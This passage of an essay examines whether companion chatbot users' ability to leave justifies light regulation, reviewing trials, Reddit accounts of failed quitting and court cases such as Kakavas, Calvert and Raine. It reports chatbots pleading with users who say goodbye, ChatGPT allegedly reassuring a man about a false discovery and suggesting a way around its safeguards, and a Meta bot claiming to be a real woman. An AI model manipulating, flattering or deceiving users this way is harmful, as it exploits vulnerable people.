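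Kirk and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which check only whether warmth makes the pattern more common. The result for warmth alone had a p-value of 0.025, equivalent to 0.05 in the more usual two-sided test, which is the conventional limit for statistical significance. The combined result was much stronger, with a p-value of 0.002. So there is fairly good evidence that warm, emotional conversation makes this pattern more common, but much less evidence about what the pattern means for the people who show it.

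### The ChatGPT trial with OpenAI

Cathy Fang of the MIT Media Lab and colleagues ran a trial with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics, and to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), summarising the results in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, report that participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also socialised slightly less. They also report that participants who chatted for longer tended to be lonelier, to socialise less and to show more emotional dependence and problematic use.

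All of these effects were small. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the changes over time might have happened without it. Participants also chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, so loneliness may have led to longer chats rather than the other way round.

Topics were assigned at random, which makes the later analysis by Shi and colleagues more informative about cause and effect. Besides the shift among people assigned to personal topics, they found a similar but smaller one among people who could talk about anything. In that group, the preference for taking personal issues to a human fell by 5.4% and the preference for AI rose by 9.5%. The researchers hadn't asked these people to discuss their feelings or instructed the model to offer emotional support.

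This finding raises a different problem from weak will. After a month, a user who takes her troubles to ChatGPT may prefer to do so and have no regrets. But the product helped create that preference, so the preference is weaker evidence that the product is good for her. Good things, such as opera or a new friendship, can also change what people prefer, so whether the change is harmful depends on what the new preference replaces.

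### Trials that found little or no harm

Guingrich and Graziano's trial included the control group that the ChatGPT trial lacked. They randomly assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or reported effects on relationships. The chatbot group wanted company and support slightly more than the word-game group after one and two weeks, but not after three.

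The follow-up survey four weeks later is the result that counts most against the view that companion chatbots are generally hard to quit. Only 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group had kept chatting at all after the study ended, while 40 of 65 in the word-game group had kept playing. By then, six were still chatting and 26 were still playing.

This is good evidence that an average adult who tries Replika for three weeks can easily stop. It is weaker evidence about the people who most concern regulators, because researchers assigned these participants to a companion they hadn't sought out. Only 78 people in the chatbot group completed the trial, so an effect on one person in 23 would have appeared in three or four of them, too few to notice. The comparison with word games may also make Replika look less habit-forming than it is, since word games are habit-forming too. A daily Wordle ends after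 a few minutes, so someone who keeps playing for years may lose very little.

In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues (also summarised by Guingrich and Graziano), 89 people used a general chatbot for social and emotional conversation every day and 60 carried on as normal. The first group became more attached to their chatbots but not more dependent on them, and they came to like spending time with other people more. This is hard to reconcile with the shift Shi and colleagues found, although liking company isn't quite the same as wanting to confide in people.

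Together, the trials suggest that a few weeks of moderate use does little harm to most people, but they can't rule out that longer or heavier use harms a minority.

### People who tried to quit

Reddit has many first-hand accounts from that minority. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 posts and comments from people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. Among the 197 that reported symptoms, 55% described chatbots dominating the writer's thoughts or behaviour, 32% described conflict with work or other parts of life, and 23% described failed attempts to cut down. Most of the cases that could be classified involved immersive role-play, and a smaller group involved attachment to a companion.

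In 28 entries, people rated an attempt to cut down or stop, often by deleting the app or account, and in 13 of them they called it helpful. One person had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats and still couldn't stop. Replacing the chatbot with something else seems to have worked better. In 18 of 19 entries about hobbies or similar pastimes, such as writing stories or playing games, people hooked on role-play said these helped. All four people who had been attached to a companion and rated making real connections said it helped. These numbers are tiny and come from people who chose to post, but they make sense if the chatbot was meeting a need that remained after the app was gone.

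The teenagers whom Namvarpour and colleagues studied describe something similar. In 60 of the 318 posts, they expressed frustration at being unable to stop, and in 15 they described quitting and going back, sometimes many times and often when they felt low. In 18 posts, they said they used Character.AI less once they had new friends, a relationship or other things to do. In another 17, they said they had stopped because the company's content filters had made the chats boring. This is weak evidence that changing the product can help people leave when willpower has failed, although the filters also annoyed many who wanted to stay.

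These accounts are hard to reconcile with rational addiction. A rational person might quit, find it harder than expected and go back once. But someone who repeatedly deletes and reinstalls an app isn't learning much from each attempt, and looks more like the naive user who always expects to behave differently tomorrow.

Like the posts that Zhu and colleagues collected, these accounts can't show how common such struggles are. Namvarpour and colleagues found the accounts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "quit".

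### Whether to call it addiction

Some psychologists think talk of chatbot addiction is a mistake. In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue that researchers are repeating the moral panics that new technologies have repeatedly set off. Researchers have already developed at least four questionnaires meant to measure ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on criteria for drug use. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues would require convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment before calling any behaviour addictive, and they found no such evidence for chatbots. They warn that using the label without it could lead to needless treatment and excessive regulation.

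They make a strong point about questionnaires. One designed for heroin addiction could easily misclassify enthusiasm or affection as illness. Someone who has just fallen in love thinks about one person all day, feels wretched when they are apart and neglects old friends. These experiences match three standard components of addiction (salience, withdrawal and conflict), yet few people would want to treat them.

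The word "addiction" also affects how people describe themselves. To Vima's *Could it be that we aren't as addicted to social media as we think* reports an experiment with 824 adults in which researchers encouraged some of them to see their Instagram use as addictive. Most of those readily agreed, even when they had no symptoms. The university that publicised Shen and colleagues' research titled its press release *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), which encourages readers to see their own use the same way. Posts in a group for people who feel addicted to chatbots may therefore partly reflect the group's vocabulary. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) goes further than the press release and compares the companies to a drug pusher giving out free samples at a schoolyard.

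Shen and colleagues reply that the posts they studied give concrete examples of the harm the critics say is missing. They compare chatbot addiction with gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization recognises although experts still argue about it. That diagnosis requires impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continued use despite negative consequences, typically over 12 months. The posts suggest that some people's chatbot use fits this description. But no clinician examined the people who wrote them, and the trials lasted a few weeks, so the critics seem right that nobody has yet established a disorder.

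The exit argument doesn't depend on whether the critics are right, however. Healthy people also have present bias, and many pay for gyms they don't visit. If many users have a considered wish to cut down and repeatedly fail to act on it, that is enough to weaken the inference that people who stay want to stay. The critics' case bears more on how strict the rules should be, because a rule designed for addicts would burden many people who simply like their chatbots.

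Researchers could estimate how many users keep chatting against their own wishes by offering regular users a free lock that they set in the morning and can't undo at night. Addiction questionnaires are a poor way to find this out. People who chat late because they prefer to would ignore the lock, and so would Becker and Murphy's rational addicts. The share of users who set it, kept using it and were still glad of it a month later would give a minimum estimate, because users who don't foresee their own lapses in self-control might not think they needed it.

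## Users who find it hardest to leave

Some users can't stop using a chatbot whenever they like, even if most can. A defender of the exit argument could treat them as exceptions, protecting children and a few other groups while leaving other adults to decide for themselves. Whether that works depends on what makes someone vulnerable.

### Two accounts of vulnerability

On one account, vulnerability is a trait of certain groups. Children, people with dementia and people with some mental illnesses may be less able to judge a product or act on that judgement, so the law gives them extra protection. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, point out that existing law mostly depends on lawmakers knowing in advance who or what needs protecting.

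On the other account, anyone can become vulnerable. The legal theorist Martha Fineman argued in *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008) that vulnerability is a constant part of human life. A 45-year-old accountant with plenty of friends belongs to no protected group, but in the months after her husband's death she may be unable to get through a night without her chatbot.

A chatbot can also make a user vulnerable. Teo and colleagues call this emergent vulnerability, because it develops during the conversations and nobody could have spotted it when the user signed up. Nguyen and colleagues found that users of companion apps became dependent after telling the chatbot about their problems and receiving support. One man talked several times to a character called Psychologist about a girl he liked, and came to rely on it for guidance. Another participant was sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels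 like I have no one else".

If vulnerability is a trait, the exit argument still holds, with exceptions. Its first premise, that adults may run their own lives, never covered children or people who can't understand what they are choosing. A contributor to *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that informed consent is meaningless for people with dementia who can't grasp that they are talking to a machine. Mental illness is a less obvious exception. Most people with depression can decide for themselves which apps to use, and a law that assumed they couldn't would help a few of them but insult many.

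If vulnerability is a condition that can come and go, lawmakers can't list in advance which users need an exception. When an accountant becomes vulnerable, she keeps her right to choose, but leaving becomes much harder, so her staying is weaker evidence that the chatbot is good for her. A year later, her staying may be good evidence again.

The exit argument is weakest when the product itself has made leaving difficult. Suppose a user could leave easily in the first week but can't by the thirtieth, partly because of how the company designed the chatbot. Her earlier freedom doesn't excuse the design. This can happen to ordinary people, since the participants who grew more attached to the warmer chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues were a cross-section of British adults.

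### OpenAI's estimate of emotional reliance

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. One sign it looks for is exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. At OpenAI's rate, that would be about 1.35 million people a week in February and 1.8 million in December. The true rate may have changed because OpenAI has trained its models to discourage this kind of reliance.

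The estimate could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in method can change the numbers a lot. It accepts some false positives in order to catch more real cases, but its method will miss someone who depends on ChatGPT and never writes anything that reveals it. The estimate also measures attachment, and a person can be very attached without wanting to leave. The share is probably much higher on companion apps, which people open for company.

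### Loneliness as cause and effect

Heavy users of companion chatbots tend to be lonelier than other people. Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots heavily, heavy use may make them lonelier, or something else, such as a divorce, may cause both.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social ties who turn to AI companions for emotional support have lower well-being. Despite the headline, this association can't show whether the chatbots made anyone lonelier.

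In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) repeatedly surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. Increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, they found only that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Dunn thinks the influence may run both ways, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. That is plausible, but the evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots seems a little firmer than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier.

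For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those 439, 108 had quit. People who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it, but people who used it mainly for companionship were about as likely to have quit as everyone else. The finding about companionship gives the exit argument some support, although nobody knows how many of the 331 who continued wanted to stop.

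Zhang and colleagues also found that people who kept using chatbots more heavily had lower well-being, and that spending less time with others in person mostly accounted for the link. But they measured in-person time and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends first and then turned to a chatbot. The indirect associations between early use and later well-being, through continued use, were also tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

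*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the experiment that gives the best evidence that chatbots can cause loneliness. Of 12,365 French adults, half had personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days while the other half went about their normal lives. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations, but compared with the control group they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and somewhat more depressed. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Guingrich and Graziano's much smaller Replika trial found no effect on loneliness, but it could easily have missed a slight one. An experiment as large as the French one, however, can detect effects too small to matter much to most participants.

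None of this shows that the same chatbot harms lonely people more than others, which is what calling loneliness a risk factor usually implies.

### Attachment anxiety and old age

Attachment anxiety, a persistent fear that loved ones will leave, is another plausible risk factor. People with this fear might find an always-available companion especially comforting and its pleas to stay especially hard to ignore. But the evidence is thin. In the 28-day trial that Fang and colleagues ran with OpenAI, people with a stronger tendency to become attached were lonelier at the end, although this finding came from an exploratory analysis. Dependence was associated with trust in the chatbot rather than with this tendency.

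There is more expert opinion than data on older users. In *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026), Wang Zhechen, a psychologist at Fudan University, says that children and older adults become attached more easily because AI is endlessly patient and compliant. The contributor to Issues in Science and Technology who wrote about dementia notes that even cognitively healthy older people attribute human qualities to voice assistants, especially if they are lonely. But Pew's survey suggests that few older people use chatbots for emotional support.

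Some of these users clearly benefit. Yang describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher with a poor memory, who likes that her AI assistant never gets impatient when she repeats a question. Studies of PARO, a robot seal for hospitals and nursing homes, found that it eased anxiety and depression in patients with dementia and often reduced their need for drugs. PARO's benefits don't depend on the patient being free to cancel. A patient who has forgotten that she subscribed to a chatbot can't decide to cancel it, so her protection has to come from a carer or from the chatbot's design.

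### Trials in which companions reduced loneliness

De Freitas, who led the audit of manipulative farewells, also led some of the main experiments in which companions helped. In one of these, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points out of 100 after talking to either the AI or the stranger. It didn't change significantly after YouTube, and it rose by 5 points among those who did nothing. Each group had only 37 to 58 people.

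In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. The first group's loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. Loneliness also declined gradually over the week in both groups, so the chatbot probably didn't cause that decline. The experiment is good evidence of relief right after a conversation, but not of lasting improvement.

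A study of 296 first-year university students tested for a longer-lasting effect. For two weeks, each student texted a random fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence diary entry each day. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Sam put students in a better mood than the diary did, but was no better at reducing loneliness.

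These results are compatible if a chatbot can comfort someone for an evening without giving them more friends. For a very isolated person, an evening's comfort could be worth a lot. Dunn, the senior author of the student study, points out that students have many chances to meet people and that companion chatbots might do more for isolated older adults. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Pilots like this need a comparison group, though, because people who sign up at their loneliest often feel better later anyway.

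Companion chatbots may even save lives. In a 2024 paper, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and about 3% credited the chatbot with halting their suicidal thoughts. The survey can't establish that Replika was responsible, because it relied on existing users' own explanations, but it would be wrong to dismiss their accounts.

Opponents of restrictions can argue that isolated users have the most to lose. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* makes this case for young people, who would lose round-the-clock support. The argument applies at least as well to a housebound widower, because he may have nobody else to talk to, while a student who loses her chatbot can visit a neighbour.

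This is a much better argument against bans than against design limits. If the law required his chatbot to let him leave when he said goodbye, the widower would still have company whenever he wanted it.

### Asymmetric paternalism

Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed a way to weigh such interests in *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003). Their principle, asymmetric paternalism, favours rules that greatly help people who make errors and do little harm to everyone else. One example is a cooling-off period for door-to-door sales, which lets a customer who bought an expensive vacuum cleaner on impulse get her money back without stopping others from keeping theirs.

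Let *p* be the share of people who make the error, *B* the amount a rule saves each of them and *C* what it costs each of the others. Leaving aside the cost of running the rule and any change in companies' profits, it passes if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose a design limit applies to 1,000 adults. If 30 of them need it and gain 200 each, while the other 970 lose 4 each, the total gain of 6,000 exceeds the total loss of 3,880, so the limit passes. If only 10 people need it, they gain 2,000 in total while the other 990 lose 3,960, so it fails. With these values, the limit passes if at least 20 people in 1,000 need it.

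For chatbots, nobody knows any of the three quantities. OpenAI's 0.15% is 1.5 people in 1,000, far too few for this limit to pass. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, one extra person in 23, or about 43 in 1,000, came to want a warm chatbot more while liking it less. That is more than enough if preventing the pattern is worth 200 to each of them. It could be worth much less, but the limit would still pass at about 88. The two figures measure different things in different groups, so the true share could easily be above or below what the limit needs to pass.

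How much a limit would take away from everyone else is just as uncertain. Averaged over the month, participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial found the warm versions about 7 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, so making every chatbot cold would probably reduce ordinary users' enjoyment somewhat. A narrower limit would reduce it less. If requiring chatbots to accept a goodbye makes other users worse off by less than 0.3 each, the rule's benefits outweigh its harms even when it saves 200 for only 1.5 people in 1,000. Nobody has measured how much any such limit would save the people it is meant to help, either.

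Averages can also hide large losses. If 8 of the 970 people in the first case are isolated and would lose 300 each because the limit spoils their only company, the total cost rises to 6,248 and the limit now fails. So it matters a great deal whether a restriction takes companionship away or only changes how the chatbot behaves when someone tries to leave.

Asymmetric paternalism is meant to appeal even to anyone who thinks that adding up gains and losses like this ignores adults' right to choose, because a rule that places almost no burden on competent adults hardly interferes with their choices. It gives much less support to a rule that is justified only because large benefits to some people outweigh large losses to others.

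### Whether companies can tell who is vulnerable

If a company could identify the 30 people who need the limit, it could restrict only them, and the other 970 would lose nothing. Even age, the easiest thing to check, is difficult to determine. The 12% error rate that Engadget reported for OpenAI's age-prediction system came from internal testing, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*.

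If 100 of 1,000 users are minors and the system misses 12% of them, 12 minors get the adult version. If it also mistakes 12% of adults for minors, 108 adults get the teenage version, more than the 88 minors it correctly identifies. A company can catch more minors by treating doubtful cases as children, but then more adults have to prove their age. ITIF objects that age checks may require users to disclose their real identities. That is a serious problem when it could connect someone's name to conversations about loneliness or sex.

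Emotional dependence is harder to detect than age because no document can show whether someone is dependent. It is also rare. Suppose 0.15% of users are dependent, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 1,350 and wrongly flag 9,985, or about seven false alarms for each real case. That error rate may be acceptable if flagged users only see a suggestion to take a break, but not if they lose access to their companion.

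A detector with more context might do better. OpenAI has worked on recognising risks that become clear only over time, but says the signs can be subtle, spread across messages or hidden in ordinary conversation. So far this work covers self-harm and harm to others, which may be easier to recognise than dependence. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, on subjects including emotional reliance, agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

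Better detection also requires more surveillance. To notice that a user has been withdrawing from her friends, a company has to analyse months of private conversation and perhaps keep a record of her emotional state. Such records can end up with a company the user never chose, as with the sale of Character.AI's chat histories. A score that identifies the most dependent users also identifies those least likely to cancel if the price goes up. A law that requires detection should therefore forbid companies to use the results for pricing or marketing.

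### Whether age alone is a defensible line

Age is a reasonable basis for deciding who has the right to choose, though it is a poor predictor of who can leave. Most people accept that a 13-year-old shouldn't have the final say over a habit that keeps her up all night, and the exit argument is about adults. An age limit is also predictable, and users don't move back and forth across it from month to month. It is crude, because some 17-year-olds are more sensible than some 30-year-olds, but the same is true of the drinking age.

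Stricter rules for minors are therefore defensible, even though many teenagers use chatbots without trouble. But turning 18 doesn't protect anyone from bereavement or attachment, and families have brought wrongful-death suits over adult users as well as teenagers. An upper age limit would be worse, since it would take away Chen Xiulan's assistant because other people have dementia.

Vulnerability in adults often can't be spotted in advance. A law that protects only minors leaves out adults like the accountant, and a law that protects only users whom a company has flagged depends on detection that doesn't yet work well. A design limit that barely affects contented users can apply to every adult, so nobody has to prove their age or let a company assess their mental health to benefit from it.

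## How courts treat a user's choice to continue

Courts usually hear the exit argument when an injured person sues and the company replies that they could have stopped. Employers once made the same argument against injured workers. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a man drilling rock in a railway cutting knew that a crane was swinging stones over his head, and one of them fell on him. His employers argued that he had accepted the danger by staying in the job. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that continuing to work despite a known risk didn't by itself show that he had agreed to bear it.

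### Where the user's choice counts

The reply can matter under four legal doctrines, and its effect differs between them.

| Doctrine | When the user's choice counts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption of risk | The user knew and understood the particular danger and freely accepted it | Defeats the claim, though many American states now only reduce damages in some of these cases |
| Comparative fault | The user was careless about their own safety | Reduces damages by the user's share of the blame |
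| Causation | The user would have come to the same harm anyway | Defeats the claim |
| Duty to warn | The danger was obvious or the user already knew about it | Defeats a claim based on a missing warning |

Assumption of risk requires more than a vague sense that something may be bad for you. A spectator near the field at a baseball game accepts that a ball may hit her, but not that her seat may collapse. Similarly, a user may know that chatbots can take up an evening without knowing that hers will try to make her feel guilty for leaving.

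In *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), a case about a casual touch football game, California's Supreme Court held that players generally can't sue over risks inherent in a sport, but that others must not increase those risks. A similar test would suit companion chatbots fairly well. Some attachment is probably inherent in talking every day to something friendly, but pleading with people who say goodbye isn't, since the companion app Flourish never did so in the audit of farewells.

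Under comparative fault, a user's choice to continue can reduce her damages without automatically barring her claim. If her loss is worth $1 million and she is 40% to blame, she gets $600,000. If she is 60% to blame, she gets $400,000 in California but usually nothing in Florida, which in 2023 barred most claims by people more than half responsible for their own injury.

A warning helps the company as well as the user, because the assumption-of-risk defence requires that the user knew of the risk. But under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many courts consult, a warning is no substitute for a safer design that the company could reasonably have adopted. On that view, a warning alone wouldn't excuse a harmful feature that was easy to remove.

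### The gambler who could have stayed away

Between June 2005 and August 2006, Harry Kakavas lost A$20.5 million playing baccarat at Crown's Melbourne casino. Crown knew something of his past. He had excluded himself from the casino in 1995, and a psychologist had diagnosed him as a pathological gambler in 1996. Crown lifted the self-exclusion in 1998 after another psychologist reported that Kakavas's treatment had worked, but still barred him because he faced criminal charges.

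In late 2004, Crown heard that Harry Kakavas was losing money in Las Vegas and contacted him about returning to its Melbourne casino. It asked for a psychologist's report. When a psychologist who had treated him declined to clear him, a senior Crown employee urged him to "try any psychologist". Crown readmitted him after he found one who wrote that she couldn't assess his suitability but passed on his assurance that he had overcome his problems.

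Kakavas argued that Crown had acted unconscionably, which in Australian law means taking unfair advantage of someone whose condition seriously impairs their judgement of their own interests. He lost in every court. In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Limited* (2013), the High Court of Australia thought his state of mind at the table was the wrong thing to focus on. He had often decided to go to the casino when he was nowhere near it, he had stayed away for months at a stretch, and he knew from experience how to exclude himself. The court also held that he had to prove Crown had "a predatory state of mind", and that indifference to his interests wasn't enough.

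*Kakavas* is about the best result the exit argument has had in court, but its reasoning doesn't fully apply to chatbots. It relies on a gap between calmly deciding to visit a casino and being tempted at the table. Kakavas lived in Queensland and had to travel to Melbourne to gamble there. A woman with a companion app on the phone beside her bed can decide to open it and give in to temptation within the same minute. She could still delete the app the next morning, when she is calmer, and a court following *Kakavas* might well say so.

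The judges also pointed out that gambling is openly adversarial, since each side is trying to take the other's money. A companion chatbot, by contrast, appeals to users because it seems to be on their side. The judges would have viewed the case differently if Crown had preyed on a widowed pensioner, or if Kakavas had been evidently drunk, adolescent or incompetent. Those exceptions protect people whose weakness is visible, so they would not cover a bereaved accountant who seems fine.

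The High Court quoted with approval the trial judge's remark that casinos have no general duty to protect gamblers from themselves "[i]n the absence of a relevant legislative provision". The case is therefore weak support for the argument that a legislature should not enact such a provision.

### The gambler who asked to be stopped

On 5 June 2006, Graham Calvert, an English greyhound trainer, phoned the bookmaker William Hill and asked it to bar him from telephone betting for six months. An employee told him he didn't need to do anything more, but then failed to set up the bar. Calvert kept betting and lost about £2 million.

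According to *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd*, the law firm Olswang's account of the 2008 trial, the judge held that a bookmaker has no general duty to save problem gamblers from themselves. But William Hill had taken on a duty to this gambler by agreeing to exclude him. It couldn't object that stopping him would infringe his autonomy, because he had asked to be stopped. The judge added that betting by phone makes it easier to lose control, since the gambler never has to find the cash or hand it over.

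Calvert proved that William Hill owed him a duty and had breached it, but he lost because the judge found that he would have ruined himself with other bookmakers anyway, though more slowly. The Court of Appeal agreed. According to Inner Temple Library's *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* (2008), the court held that the duty was to stop him betting by telephone with William Hill, not to stop him gambling altogether, and said it couldn't ignore his probable losses elsewhere.

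In the first half of this reasoning, the liberty premise counts against the company. If a chatbot company offers a lock that users set in the morning, and the lock fails at night, respecting the users' choice to set it is a reason to hold the company to its promise.

The second half is more awkward, because it excuses a company when its rivals would have done the same damage. For chatbots, how well this argument works would depend on why the user stayed. A user who just wanted companionship might have installed a rival app within days, but one attached to a particular character couldn't have found that character anywhere else. A company that benefits from this lock-in would have more trouble arguing that the user would have come to the same harm with a competitor.

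Lee Gibson lost about £1.48 million on Betfair's betting exchange between 2009 and 2019 and never asked to be excluded. He told Betfair that he was comfortable with his spending and showed it evidence of his wealth. Wiggin's *High Court confirms Calvert* (2024), another law firm's summary, reports the trial judge's view that Betfair would have assumed responsibility if Gibson had asked to be excluded. Because he hadn't, it mattered whether Betfair knew or should have known about his gambling problem, and the judge found that it did not know and should not have known.

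Gibson appealed, and the Court of Appeal ruled against him on the same point in *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* (2025). The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) reads the judgment as confirming that operators must intervene only when they have actual or constructive knowledge of problem gambling. But the court expressly left open whether a gambler could sue an operator that had such knowledge and did nothing.

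Chatbot companies may find it harder than Betfair did to say they didn't know a user was struggling to stop. Betfair had betting records, financial documents and Gibson's reassurances, and the trial judge accepted that it would have been very difficult to identify a problem gambler from data alone. A chatbot company's records may include a message such as "I've tried to quit you three times". The gambling cases don't establish whether a court would count a message that no employee has read as knowledge.

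### The social-media trials

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley or K.G.M. She blamed the platforms for an addiction that began in her childhood and for damage to her mental health. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which they said led to longer and less intentional use. They focused on design partly to get around Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for what other people post. The argument also challenged the idea that she had chosen to spend so much time on the platforms.

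The companies' public response mostly concerned causation and the nature of their products. In Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), Meta says that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Google says that YouTube is a streaming platform and not a social media site. Neither company argues in these statements that Kaley could have logged off. That argument would have been awkward to make because Kaley started as a small child.

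The jury answered yes to every question about negligence and failure to warn, by ten votes to two, according to Good Morning America. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reports a nine-to-three vote on damages and how to divide them, the smallest majority California allows in a civil case. The jury set compensation at $3 million, assigned 70% to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and found that both had acted with malice. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) gives the punitive damages as $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube.

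The companies' shares of responsibility add up to 100%, so Kaley's own conduct did not reduce her award. This doesn't necessarily mean the jurors thought she had no responsibility, because they may never have had to consider it.

The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to order a new trial in June, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July. Other cases have ended without a verdict. A Florida teenager dropped his claim against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). In the autumn, all four companies settled with two more plaintiffs, aged 16 and 18, on confidential terms. Snap settled last, in the week set for opening statements (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*).

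The Los Angeles verdict shows that jurors can blame heavy use on a product's design even though users could log out. But a jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and the plaintiffs in these cases were children when they were allegedly harmed. A jury might be much less sympathetic to someone who signed up at 35.

### Garcia and Raine

The best-known chatbot suits also concern teenagers. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had become attached to a character based on *Game of Thrones*.

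The companies argued that free speech protections barred the claims, as they had barred earlier suits blaming songs and games for suicides. They also relied on users' right to receive the chatbot's words, a point similar to the exit argument's first premise. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the suit go ahead. She accepted that Character Technologies could invoke its users' rights, but wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not about the ideas expressed in it.

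This distinction is easy to apply to an age check but harder to apply to "Please don't leave", which is a message and may also be a design feature. No appeal court will decide the question in this case, because Google and Character.AI settled it. Browning (2026), in *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, notes similar suits against the two companies in New York, Texas and Colorado.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company relied directly on the user's conduct in its defense. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued in California that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan. In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product. It pointed out that under its terms, users under 18 need a parent's permission, no one may get around safety measures, and people use the service at their own risk.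 It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used it.

These points belong to different doctrines, and some are stronger than others:

- The terms of use are an attempt at assumption of risk. A general clause about using a service at your own risk tells a user nothing about this particular danger, and American law usually lets minors back out of contracts.
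- His earlier suicidal thoughts bear on causation. They could defeat the claim if he would have died anyway, but a company can also be liable for making an existing danger worse.
- Misuse generally helps a manufacturer only if it couldn't have foreseen the use. His parents allege that ChatGPT itself suggested a way around its safeguards, by telling him that it could discuss suicide for a story.
- The 100 referrals are evidence that OpenAI warned him. They are also evidence that its system detected the danger again and again and kept the conversation going.

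### Adults who kept talking

The argument that users are free to leave should be strongest in cases about adults. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025, and six of them concerned adults. One plaintiff, Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter then in his late forties, came to believe over three weeks of conversation that he and ChatGPT had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He could have closed the window at any time, but he asked dozens of times whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him that it was.

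A defendant would have difficulty arguing that Brooks knowingly accepted the risk of delusion, since he kept asking about that risk and getting a false answer. Comparative fault is a more promising defence, because a jury could think that an adult who suspects he is losing touch with reality should ask a person, and reduce Brooks's damages.

The exit argument is even harder to apply to two other cases that Browning describes. In one, OpenAI and Microsoft face a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a Connecticut man with a mental illness to kill his mother and himself. Even if he chose to keep using ChatGPT, his mother had no part in that choice. The other case concerns Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef with cognitive problems after a stroke. A Meta chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman and invited him to an address in New York, and he died after a fall on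 his way there. He didn't know that he was talking to a machine. Even lighter rules would cover that, because they include rules against deception.

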